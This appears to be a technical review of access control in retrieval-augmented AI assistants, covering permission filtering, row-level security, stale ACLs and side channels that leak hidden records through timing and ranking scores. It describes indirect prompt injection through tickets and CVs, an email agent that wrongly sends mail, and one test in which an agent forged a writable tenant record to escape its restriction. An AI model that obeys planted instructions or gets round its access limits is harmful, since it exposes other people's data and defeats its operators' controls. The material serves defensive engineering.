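# Access control, redaction and secret scanning in AI applications that read untrusted text

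## How a secret can leak through an AI application that reads untrusted text

Many companies now give their staff an AI assistant that uses the company's own documents to answer questions. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model wasn't trained on the company's files, so the software around it searches them for each question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work at Facebook AI Research in 2020.

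The same assistants often read text from outside the company, such as incoming email, web pages and customer messages. The model then receives private documents and outsiders' text in the same input, and an outsider can sometimes word that text so that the model reveals what the documents contain. Developers train models to resist this. They also use older security tools that don't depend on how the model responds: permission checks on documents, redaction (removing or replacing sensitive text), scanners that look for passwords and keys, and limits on where an application can send data.

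For example, a company's assistant might be able to search thousands of documents, including these three. A wiki page that every employee may read explains how to restart the billing database and includes the database password, which somebody pasted there years ago. A salary file lists what everyone earns, and only the finance department may read it. A support ticket contains a complaint about an invoice that a customer submitted through a web form. The password and the salaries are secrets, meaning information whose exposure does harm. The password is also a credential, because whoever has it can log in. The ticket is untrusted text because someone outside the company's control wrote it.

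### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the application ingests documents by copying them from the wiki, the file store and the ticket system, often through a service account that can read all of them. It splits each document into chunks, the passages it will later search and retrieve. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk size, since a large chunk blurs its central idea and a small one can split a thought. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. An index stores these vectors. The password is now in both the wiki and the assistant's own store, but the wiki's access control list (ACL), the list of users and groups who may read the page, was copied only if a developer arranged for it.

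When an employee asks something, the application embeds the question too and picks out the few chunks whose vectors lie nearest. A second model, the reranker, may put them in a finer order. None of this arithmetic concerns permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call the omission a gap between relevance and authorisation, and they write down what a secure search would have to return. For a query q from a user u, over a collection D of documents d, it is the set

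{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where θ is a threshold of relevance and P is the permission rule. An ordinary search computes only the condition before the "and".

Next the application builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: the developer's standing instructions, the question, earlier turns of the conversation and the retrieved chunks. The model generates its reply from this context. Many assistants also have tools, which are functions such as sending an email or running another search. The model may request a tool instead of answering. The application then carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Arceo and Narsing find two weaknesses in this loop. Tools often run with the assistant's credentials when they should run with the user's, and text from early turns stays in the conversation without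 a fresh permission check. For example, an employee who leaves the finance department at noon can still have that morning's salary figures in an open conversation.

A secret can also leak through the application's logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to record enough to notice an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. The advice is sensible, but such a log holds another copy of every secret that reached the context, and the people allowed to read the log are seldom the people allowed to read the salary file.

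### Text that the model treats as an instruction

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. The model may follow these instructions as if the user had given them. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead put the text where a search would find it, or send it by email, without ever using the assistant. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve him for interview.

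*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) notes that a plain text file is enough for the attack. An attacker can also hide the words from human readers by making them white on a white background. The text doesn't have to look like a command either. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes a bad request seem reasonable. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will have trouble catching a malicious ticket that reads like an ordinary complaint.

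Applications use tags to divide a model's context into roles, such as user and tool, so that the model can tell which text is data. The model should use text from a tool to inform its answer, but should not follow commands in it. However, the model still receives everything as one continuous stream of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer the source of a passage from how it sounds, so a model can treat a stranger's text as a user's request if it is written like one, despite its tag.

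Older software solved a similar problem in its machinery. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection. Parameterised queries ended this where developers adopted them, because the database engine can then never interpret the form's contents as a command, whatever they are. Modern processors can likewise mark regions of memory as not executable. An LLM has no equivalent, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set out to define exactly what it lacks. They treat a model g as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d some data and x a probe, a short command unrelated to the task. The separation score is

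sep(g) = E[ 𝒟( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

which is the average difference 𝒟 between what the model produces when the probe sits among the data and what it produces when the probe sits among the instructions. Suppose the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. A model with good separation writes "murder" only if the probe was among its instructions. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero, since it receives the same text both times. Apart from the role tags, joining is what a RAG application does.

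Researchers disagree on whether this will last. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the architecture that rotates the vectors representing data, so that the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. The paper claims that this makes it easier for a model to avoid executing an injection, which is much less than a parameterised query guarantees. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that the methods now in common use (delimiters, role labels and written warnings) are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

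### Three routes to exposure

Whether an answer leaks something depends on the policy for the document behind it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines disclosure as the release or reconstruction of protected content beyond what its policy permits, and allows that protected content may still support an answer. For example, a company might let a department head learn that payroll is within budget without showing him any individual salary.

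The simplest leak occurs when a user asks for information they aren't allowed to see. Suppose a salesman asks the assistant what the head of engineering earns. He has no access to the salary file, but a chunk of it is the best match for his question, so an application without a permission rule puts that chunk in the context, and the model answers correctly. Defences against injection don't help, because nobody has manipulated the model. The developer could instruct the model to refuse questions about pay, but the finance director is allowed to ask them, so the model would have to tell the two people apart however the salesman phrased his question. If the search checks the user's permissions, the chunk never reaches the model.

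A planted instruction can leak a secret without the user doing anything wrong. Suppose the finance director asks for a summary of the customer's complaint, and the ticket contains a passage telling the assistant to look up salaries and include them in a reply to the customer. If the model complies, the application searches the salary file on the director's behalf. Every permission check correctly passes, because she is allowed to read the file. The harm occurs when the figures leave the company in a message, in a link or through some other tool. Microsoft observes that such attacks rely on the application having the same access as its user. Permissions therefore limit what a planted instruction can reach. If a warehouse clerk had asked for the summary, the instruction could not have exposed any salaries, but it could still have exposed the database password, which the clerk, like everyone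 else, is allowed to read.

A secret can leak without an attacker. Suppose a new engineer asks how to restart the billing database, and the assistant quotes the wiki page, including the password. She then pastes the answer into a channel she shares with an outside contractor. An access check would not have prevented this, because she was entitled to read the page. The password should not have been in the text. Accidents can also resemble injections. Zverev and colleagues describe a simulated email client in which the model is instructed never to act on requests inside emails. A man named Daniel, who means no harm and is addressing a human, writes about a team-building event and asks for an email to confirm receipt. The model's task is only to summarise the message, but it calls the function that sends mail.

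### Checks, privileges and confused deputies

Computer security researchers had names for these failures long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, two of which are especially relevant here.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. A company that restricts access to a wiki page but not to the copy in its assistant's index fails this requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed in the meantime. An index that copied its ACLs last week has this problem, and so does a long conversation that still contains text retrieved under an earlier check. Once the application has combined the retrieved documents into a single context, the system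 can no longer check access to each one separately. Arceo and Narsing therefore treat the model as untrusted and assume that it may leak anything it receives, so the application must enforce isolation before it builds the context.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified this mainly by the damage that accidents and errors can do, so the principle applies to the engineer's password as much as to the hostile ticket. Microsoft's guidance for developers recommends few privileges, which the application grants when a task needs them and removes after each use. This is hard to apply to a general assistant because it has no fixed job. Summarising a ticket does not require the salary file, but the next question might, so someone or something has to decide which privileges go with each request. If the model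 decides, the text of the ticket can influence the decision.

The third idea is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. The idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having both its own authority and its user's, with no way to keep the two apart.

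His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would use its own token to write statistics and the user's token to write debugging output, so a user without a token for the billing file could not have damaged that file. The assistant is harder to fix. An application can attach the finance director's authority to a search, but it cannot determine whether her question or the customer's ticket prompted the search, because the same model has processed both. For this reason, David C calls LLMs inherently confusable deputies and recommends reducing the consequences of confusion. He cites a rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had read the ticket could open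 only what the customer may open. This would protect the salaries, but the assistant could no longer compare the complaint with the company's internal accounts for the director.

### Where each control can act

A model-level defence relies on the model's behaviour. Examples include training a model to give its user's instructions priority over text in a web page, and telling it to ignore commands in documents. Microsoft's Spotlighting is also a model-level defence. It puts delimiters around outside text, inserts a marker throughout it or encodes it, to help the model distinguish it from the user's words. A non-model control operates outside the answering model, and nothing the model writes can switch it off. Google recommends both kinds for agents, with policy engines as external guardrails, and Microsoft's guidance tells developers to assume that some injections will succeed.

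A control that runs outside the model can still fail. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. A permission check is deterministic if the permissions are right. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections, runs separately from the answering model but is probabilistic. A secret scanner can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

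| Stage | What contains the secret | Non-model controls that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion and chunking | Copies of the wiki page and salary file | Credential scanning, redaction, attaching the ACL to each chunk |
| Indexing | Stored text and vectors | Separate indexes, limits on who may query them |
| Search | Candidate chunks | Permission check for the person asking |
| Building the context | Chunks beside the question and the ticket | Redaction, a further credential scan |
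| Generation | The model's input and unfinished output | None; only model-level defences act here |
| Tool calls | A request that the application has yet to carry out | Permission check on the tool, egress control (a limit on where data may go), the user's approval |
| Answer | Text on its way to a reader | Credential scanning, blocking of untrusted links and images, a check on who will see it |
| Logging | Copies of the context and the answer | Redaction before storage, an ACL on the log |

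Controls before generation limit what the model can reveal, and controls after it limit where the output can go. Connecting the two requires keeping some control over data after releasing it to someone with a right to read it, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "putting strings on information." ADEPT, a system of their day, tracked the classification of every input to a file and gave the output the highest label among them. An assistant built on that principle would mark any answer that drew on the salary file as finance only. The application could then refuse to send the answer to a customer, even if the finance director appeared to request it. Saltzer and Schroeder described such systems as rare and their mechanisms as incomplete.

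## Access control at the moment of retrieval

An application can identify the user only when a question arrives, so the search is the earliest step at which it can decide what that user may read. Under the rule given above, the search returns a document only if it is relevant to the question and the user has permission to read it. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) places the decision at this step because a RAG application, not its user, chooses the text added to the model's input.

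Most searches return a fixed number of results, k, instead of everything above a threshold. The order of the two conditions then matters. Let D_u be the part of the collection D that user u may read. Pre-filtering computes

top_k(q, D_u)

which is the k most relevant chunks among those the user may read. Post-filtering computes

top_k(q, D) ∩ D_u

which takes the k most relevant chunks in the whole collection and removes the forbidden ones. Neither method returns a forbidden chunk if the policy is right. But post-filtering can return fewer than k chunks, or none, even when the collection contains a good answer that the user is entitled to read.

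### From the source document to the query

In the example company, the file store's ACL allows the finance group to read the salary file. The service that copies the file into the assistant's index must also copy the ACL onto every chunk, because the search returns chunks rather than files. When the salesman asks about pay, the application identifies him through the company's login system, which issues a signed token listing his groups. The application turns those groups into a filter that accepts only chunks marked for sales or for all staff. The salary chunks are marked for finance, so they never enter his results.

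Arceo and Narsing built this sequence into OGX, an open-source framework for AI applications. OGX denies access unless a rule permits it, and it checks the user's attributes when a request arrives, when it selects a store to search and when it reads the stored rows. Their guarantee concerns tenants, which are customers or business units that share one system but must not see each other's data. It depends on the login system matching each token to the right tenant, the ownership label that a document receives at ingestion never changing, and the database correctly applying the filter it is given.

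Small errors can break this chain. While developing a system that reads tenant numbers from group names, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (*The Stochastic Deputy*, 2026) found that their code accepted digits from any script. A group name written with Arabic-Indic digits therefore gave access to the same tenant as the same name in ordinary digits, although an administrator would have seen two different groups.

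Labels can also be missing. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, tested this on 192 documents. A permission filter kept restricted documents out when the labels were complete. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as readable, the models again copied restricted text word for word, at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. A filter can exclude unlabelled chunks instead. Some employees will then miss documents they are entitled to read, but they are likely to complain, whereas few people report receiving a document they should not have.

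### Roles, attributes and relationships

The policy P can take several forms. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to people, so P permits access to a document if the user holds one of the roles on the document's list. This suits the salary file, which people may read for as long as they work in finance. It works poorly for narrower rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. With roles alone, the insurer would need a separate role for every claim.

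Attribute-based access control grants or denies access based on properties of the person, the document and the circumstances. The insurer could permit access to a claim if the person asking is its assigned officer. A role is then one attribute among many. Arceo and Narsing warn that such a policy becomes harder to manage as the number of tenants, roles and resource types grows.

Relationship-based access control stores relationships as links in a graph and permits access if a chain of links connects the person to the document. For example, an accountant can open the salary file if the accountant belongs to the payroll team, the team can view a folder, and the folder contains the file. Shared drives work roughly like this, since files inherit permissions from folders. Moving a file to another folder changes one link but may change access for several hundred people.

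*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that combines these forms by requiring both a role and a relationship before releasing a document. The gate applies a policy written by an accountable authority and never reads the text of the request, so rephrasing the request cannot change the decision.

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, had a language model judge whether a question suits the role of the person asking. They argue that exact labels take a lot of work to maintain, while a manager can describe a role in a few sentences and change the description at any time. They tested this on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a wizard may learn about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. The correct response was to block 261 of their 389 queries and allow the other 128. They compared the system with a static filter that matched the user's role against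 each document's tags.

With the best of four small models, the learned filter handled 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 91% for the static filter. The difference is larger for the most serious error, letting a forbidden query through. The learned filter blocked 91% of the forbidden queries and missed about 23, while the static filter blocked 98% and missed about 5. Judging by the precision figures, both filters also refused roughly a quarter of the legitimate queries.

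Even the static filter's errors were partly an effect of the test. Lorenzo and colleagues trace them to a similarity threshold that excluded relevant documents, and to the model answering from its training data about a published game. That training data would not include an employee's salary, so the static filter would probably do better on private documents. The test also used only ordinary questions, both direct and indirect, and did not include attempts to manipulate the filter. An attacker could try to manipulate a filter that reads the question by changing the question's wording. Liu and colleagues cite a related weakness in another system, whose confidentiality filter caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have caught when users left out the project's name.

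Databases need finer checks than documents. Suppose the assistant can query the payroll database, and a department head asks about an employee named Anna. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks: whether his role covers payroll data at all, whether he may access Anna's record, and which fields to mask. He might see her job title but not her salary. The application must make these decisions before it runs the query. It must make some of them before it asks him which Anna he means, because a list of matching employees would disclose who is in the database.

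A company can avoid much of this by building a separate index for each tenant. Each search then runs only on one tenant's index, so it cannot return another tenant's chunks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this as the strongest isolation, but storage and complexity multiply with the number of boundaries. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) reports that Amazon's guidance for systems with many tenants emphasises separate indexes or filters on a namespace, which is a labelled partition of one index.

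Separate indexes work well for twenty customers who share no documents. Within a company, however, a contract that both finance and legal may read must be copied into both indexes or put in a third index for shared documents, and n groups can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of readers. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes newer schemes that build the access policy into the vectors, for example by rotating the vectors differently for each policy, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy. Several policies can then share one index with less reliance on filters, though a shared index may still leak information through side channels.

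### Leakage with and without the check

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect of a permission check by switching it on and off. They created three tenants, finance, engineering and legal, each with 100 synthetic documents on partly overlapping topics. They also varied whether the loop of searches and tool calls ran on the company's server or in the client, the software on the user's side. Each of the four configurations received 300 legitimate queries, 300 probes in which a user of one tenant asked about another tenant's documents, and 90 probes that contained injections.

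Without the check, 98% to 100% of the cross-tenant probes returned at least one chunk that the user was not allowed to read, compared with none when the check was on. The high leak rate follows almost directly from the design of the probes. When a finance user asks for engineering documents, those are the best match, and a single forbidden chunk counted as a leak.

A separate benchmark in the same paper found leaks in only 52% of queries without the check. Arceo and Narsing do not explain the difference, but the two tests measured different things. The benchmark used artificial vectors, with a similarity of about 0.95 between tenants, to study retrieval quality, while the probes targeted other tenants' documents. In the benchmark, the user's own chunks probably often ranked highest. Leakage without a check therefore depends heavily on who is asking and what they ask, and neither figure is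 an estimate of how often a deployed assistant would leak.

The benchmark also suggests that the check improves the results. The mean reciprocal rank, which equals 1 when a relevant chunk always ranks first, rose from 0.700 to 1.000 with either the check or a separate index for each tenant. Precision@5, the share of returned chunks that are relevant, is weaker evidence. It rose from 0.200 to 0.433 with the check but stayed at 0.200 with separate indexes, which also exclude every foreign chunk. The check probably scored higher because it returned fewer than five chunks, so the same relevant chunk made up a larger share of them.

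The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 to identify the user through the authentication server and less than one to evaluate the policy. By comparison, the model took three to seven seconds to answer through a hosted service. Moving the loop to the server increased the median time by much more than the check did.

| Where the loop ran | Permission check | Injection probes that leaked | Median time to answer |
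|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s |
| Client | On | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server | Off | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s |
| Server | On | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

The checked configurations were slightly faster only because the hosted model's response times varied. The client with the check leaked as little as the server did, but only because it called the checked search. Someone who had taken control of the client could call an unchecked search instead. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend the server where tenants do not trust each other. They accept the client, which has about twice the throughput under heavy load, where tenants trust each other.

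In the injection test, users worded their queries to override the model's instructions, impersonate another role, exploit debugging features or manipulate the context. The wording did not affect the permission check, because the check does not depend on what the query asks for. In configurations without the check, the search returned whatever matched the query. These configurations leaked less on the injection queries than on plain questions about other tenants, so the injected wording probably contributed little to the leaks.

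This is good evidence that a user cannot get past a permission filter by writing a persuasive prompt. It does not apply to the customer's ticket in the earlier example, where the planted instruction relies on the finance director's own access rights. Checking the permissions of the person asking also does not check those of anyone else who will see the answer.

### The cost of filtering late

Post-filtering is the easiest method to build, because it works with any vector database. OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, part of the documentation for a permission-checking service, describes it as the most common approach. The application retrieves candidates, checks the user's access to all of them in one request to the service, and passes only the permitted ones to the model. This works well if the user is allowed to read most of what the search finds.

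Filtering results after the search works badly for a user with narrow access. Suppose that an employee may read 1% of the chunks, and that permission is independent of relevance. If the search fetches the five best matches, the filter leaves 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 chunks on average, and about 95% of searches return nothing, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. To compensate, the application would have to fetch 500 candidates to end up with five readable chunks on average, and roughly 900 for a 95% chance of at least five. The real loss is often smaller, because permission and relevance usually go together. Accountants, for example, tend to ask about accounts. The loss will be worst when an employee asks about a subject on which other departments have written far more than their own.

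Arceo and Narsing tested post-filtering with sqlite-vec, a small search library that cannot apply the filter during the search. The application fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. No forbidden chunk got through at any collection size, but the application missed most of the relevant chunks in larger collections. Recall@5, the share of the relevant chunks that appear among the final five, fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000.

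Recall falls when other tenants' documents are added while the set a user may read stays the same size. If the user could read a constant share of the chunks, the expected number of readable results would not change as the collection grew. All four measured values equal 100 divided by the number of chunks, which would fit a readable set of about 100. This regularity probably reflects how the test collection was built, and real documents would produce a less regular decline. Arceo and Narsing report that databases able to filter during the search kept recall at 1.000 at every size, and they recommend pgvector, Qdrant or Milvus for this reason.

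Pre-filtering also has drawbacks. The application can ask a permission service for a list of every document the user may read and search only those documents, an approach OpenFGA supports. For a senior employee, the list may contain tens of thousands of entries. Baig and colleagues had a similar problem with a hotel database, where one user could have access to many hotels. When the query used a function to check whether each row's hotel was in the user's set, the database could not use its index, and they measured a 57-fold difference in latency. Rewriting the check as a join let the database use the index again, as long as the hotel column had one. Labelling each chunk with a few groups that may read it avoids the long list, but the labels can go out of date.

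Security is another reason not to filter late. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, the store has already returned the forbidden chunk, and only the filter keeps it from the model. The application may also have written the unfiltered results to a log. Namboothiri (2026), in *Authorization-First Retrieval*, treats retrieval as correct only if authorisation comes first and determines which documents the search may consider.

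Liu and colleagues report Namboothiri's finding that fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. It is unclear from their summary whether Namboothiri counted the forbidden chunks before or after the filter ran, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as the share of answers that leak. If permission is independent of relevance, a user who may read two thirds of a collection will have at least one forbidden chunk among the top five in 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87% of searches. A result of 86.1% before filtering would therefore be unremarkable, since a working filter would remove all of those chunks, but the same result after filtering would mean that the filters had failed.

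### Checks that developers forget

A filter protects only the searches that include it. An assistant may have tools for finding documents, listing invoices and looking up customers, and each may read several tables. Baig and colleagues observe that with n tools and m tables, there are on the order of nm places where a developer can forget the filter. Twelve tools and twenty tables would give up to 240 such places. A missing filter causes no error message. The tool returns data, the model writes a fluent answer, and the user may not realise that some of the data belongs to someone else.

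Row-level security puts the access rule in the database. An administrator attaches the rule to a table once, and the engine adds it to every query on that table. If a tool queries for the five nearest chunks without specifying permissions, the engine still selects only from rows whose group is among the user's groups. Pradhan, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance in Databases*, list PostgreSQL, SQL Server, Oracle and Snowflake among the products that offer this or something similar. The main advantage of row-level security over a filter in the application is that developers don't need to remember to add the rule to each new tool.

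*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two ways of organising the data behind an assistant. One kept vectors and permissions in separate tables and combined the results in application code, while the other used a single PostgreSQL query. Over 1,000 queries, cross-tenant leakage was 0.2% with the separate tables and zero with the single query. On 50,000 documents, the single query also cut the median time for a search restricted by tenant and category from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds.

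The 0.2% leakage rate is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only two queries, both of which leaked through simulated bugs in the application's filter. The rate therefore reflects the bugs in the simulation, not how often developers make such mistakes. Both versions also ran on PostgreSQL, so neither tested a specialised vector database.

Budigi and Sirigiri's sample query selects the tenant with an ordinary WHERE clause, the part of a database query that states which rows to return. A developer who writes another query can leave that clause out, so the sample does not support their claim that nobody can forget the filter. That guarantee would need a row-level security policy on the table, which PostgreSQL also provides.

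Neither method determines whether the database applies the access rule before or after the vector search. If the database first takes the nearest vectors from an approximate index and then applies the rule, the user receives no forbidden rows but may receive too few permitted ones. Developers therefore have to test recall as well as leakage.

Complicated access rules can also slow queries. Pradhan and colleagues found that a simple condition usually adds almost no time, whereas conditions that depend on rules in other tables can slow queries considerably. For example, an order might be visible only if its supplier is visible, and the supplier only if its region is approved. The researchers compared several ways of enforcing such policies in PostgreSQL, including row-level security, protected views and automatic query rewriting. No method was best in every case, but query rewriting and indexes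 designed around the policy were the most reliable. A document assistant can keep the condition simple by storing the permitted groups directly on each chunk's row.

Baig and colleagues suggest that a team not allowed to change the database should force every query through one module, which adds the filter and rejects any query written by hand. This catches forgotten filters nearly as well as their stronger design, in which the application's account has no direct access to the tables, so a query that bypasses the rule fails with an error. The module is weaker against someone who gets around it, which exposes every tenant's data. The deployment they measured used the module.

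The rule also depends on whose permissions apply, and the model must not supply that information. Many tools take a tenant's identifier as an argument and then check that the caller is entitled to that tenant. This is safe when an ordinary program fills in the argument. But a model fills it in after reading untrusted text, so a planted instruction can make it name a different hotel from the one its user is working on. If the user also manages that hotel, the check passes. One successful injection can therefore affect everything the user may read.

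Baig and colleagues tested this with eight model configurations. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible pretext, it made 26 requests outside the intended hotel, and all 26 were allowed even though the hotel argument was validated correctly. When they removed the argument, the model could not name another hotel in a tool call. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent escaped the restriction by forging the record of which hotel it was working on, which was stored where it could write. The application should therefore take the tenant from a signed credential that the agent cannot alter.

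### Stale permissions and over-shared files

An index contains a copy of the permissions, and the copy can become outdated. The effect depends on what the developer stored. Suppose the salary chunks carry the name of the finance group, and the application looks up a user's current groups each time the user asks a question. An accountant who moves to marketing loses access as soon as the company directory records the move. If the chunks instead listed every member of the group, the accountant would keep access until an update removed her name.

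Looking up groups does not help when a document's ACL changes. If a folder's owner removes the sales team's access, every chunk stays marked as readable by sales until the next update reaches it. A folder with 2,000 documents of 30 chunks each would require 60,000 chunk updates. This is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls metadata filtering brittle where policies change. Arceo and Narsing assume that ownership labels never change, so their finding of zero leakage applies only to fixed permissions.

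Storing a document's metadata and vector in one database removes the delay between updating them. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds when the two were stored separately, and none when both changed in one transaction. The application still has to learn about permission changes made in the wiki or file store.

A live check avoids relying on the copy. *RAG with Access Control*, a tutorial from the vector database company Pinecone, checks each retrieved document against SpiceDB, a permission database that stores relationships. The tutorial gives a user access to two documents, asks a question, then withdraws access to one document and asks again. The assistant should no longer find the answer. An organisation can run the same test on its own assistant and time how long a document remains available after access is withdrawn. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the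 identities of people and software, recommends agreeing a limit for that delay and checking current group membership and document classification on every request.

The two methods work well together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines a metadata filter with a second check on the retrieved chunks, and puts the most restricted documents in their own partition. If the second check uses live permissions, it removes chunks whose metadata still allows a user who has since lost access. It examines only a handful of candidates, most of which the user can read, so it discards a much smaller share of results than post-filtering the whole collection would. It cannot recover a document that the user has only just gained permission to read, because the outdated filter has already excluded it. This inconveniences the user but does not expose any data.

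Caching can bypass all of these checks. Suppose the finance director asks what the head of engineering earns, and the application caches the answer. When the salesman asks the same question, the application returns the cached answer without running a search, so it never checks his permissions. *Systematization of Knowledge* notes that some frameworks label cached data with a tenant identifier, which separates two companies but not two employees of the same company. To separate employees, the application would also have to record which documents the answer came from and check the new user's access to each of them.

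Even a live check enforces whatever permissions the source system contains, including bad ones. Suppose a manager saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder open to all staff, and for years nobody found it because nobody knew where to look. An employee who asks the assistant about redundancies can now receive the list in seconds, and the permission check passes because the ACL lets everyone read it. For this reason, NHIMG advises companies to look for files with inherited or overly generous access. Searching for sensitive subjects from an ordinary employee's account before launch would find some of them. The company should then correct the ACL in the file store, because a correction made only in the index would be overwritten the next time the application copied the permissions.

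## What restricted documents give away through a shared index

Correct permissions keep a restricted document out of the results, but the document can still affect the search. If finance and sales share one index, a salary file that only finance can read may change how long a salesperson's search takes, or how the engine scores the documents the salesperson is allowed to read. These effects are called side channels because they can indirectly reveal information about the file.

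*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) describes the general problem with databases that post-filter, meaning they run the query Q on the whole collection D before applying the permission rule P. The result, P(Q(D)), contains nothing forbidden, but anything the user can observe that depends on Q(D) may reveal hidden data. Earlier attacks used such signals to test whether a guessed value existed, but Espiritu and Cash recovered whole records without having to guess them.

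### Response times in PostgreSQL

Row-level security in PostgreSQL normally applies the permission rule to a row before it runs any condition from the user's query, because a condition can have visible effects. For example, if a condition divided by a hidden value, an error message would show that the value was zero. But checking permissions first often stops the database from using an index, so it has to read the whole table. PostgreSQL therefore makes an exception for operators marked as leakproof, such as "equals" and "less than", which have no explicit side effects. It may use these to search the index first and then apply the permission rule to the rows it finds.

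This exception reveals hidden rows through response time. For a table T, a query takes roughly

time(Q, T) + time(P, Q(T))

where the second term is the time needed to check the rule on every matching row. That term is close to zero when nothing matches. When a hidden row matches, the database checks the rule, rejects the row and returns an empty result slightly later. For example, a salesman who could query the payroll table for salaries between 90,000 and 100,000 would get an empty result either way, but a slower one would suggest that somebody earns that much. He could then narrow the range.

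Espiritu and Cash tested this on a hospital database with a million patient rows, in which each doctor could see only the patients of one clinic. The attacker logged in as a doctor and could send any read query. When the permission rule looked up the doctor's clinic in another table, one timing comparison was almost always right on an idle server. Its accuracy fell to 96.4% when other users kept the processor 95% busy, but four repetitions brought it back to about 99.9%. When the rule instead read the clinic from a session setting, one comparison was right only 72.7% of the time on an idle server, and eight repetitions raised this to 95.6%.

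### Ranking scores in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are text search engines that give rare words more weight than common ones. The weight of a word t is

idf(t) = log( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

where N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain t. Both engines include hidden documents in these counts. Suppose an index holds 1,000 documents, and the word "redundancy" appears in only one, which the salesman may read. Its weight is then 6.50. If one hidden document also contains the word, the weight is 5.99, so his own document's score for that word drops by about 8%.

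This older leak works only for words the attacker already has in mind. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete queries reveal more. Their scores depend on which indexed words begin with the letters typed, so an attacker can discover an unknown word letter by letter. Some indexes also store sequences of up to four words to speed up autocomplete. The researchers recovered these sequences from a collection of Enron emails and joined the overlapping ones into approximate text. One reconstructed email contained a login name and password.

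| What the attack recovered | Queries | Time | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers of a million patients | 40.4 million | 150 min | 99.99% |
| Number, postcode and age matched for 100,000 patients, given the values in each column | 14.3 million | about 75 min | 100% |
| Word sequences in 100 emails | 6.0 million | 60 min | 100% |
| Word sequences in 1,000 emails | 31.8 million | 361 min | 100% |

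These results were obtained under favourable conditions. The hospital data fitted in memory, and the email index did not change during the attack. The email attack also required permission to add documents, run autocomplete queries and see numerical scores. Rate limits would make bulk recovery difficult, but an attacker who wants one person's record needs far fewer queries. Recovering each social security number took about 40 queries on average.

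Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to all three projects in January 2026. Elastic treated the problem as low priority, and PostgreSQL and OpenSearch acknowledged the report.

### How far this applies to an assistant

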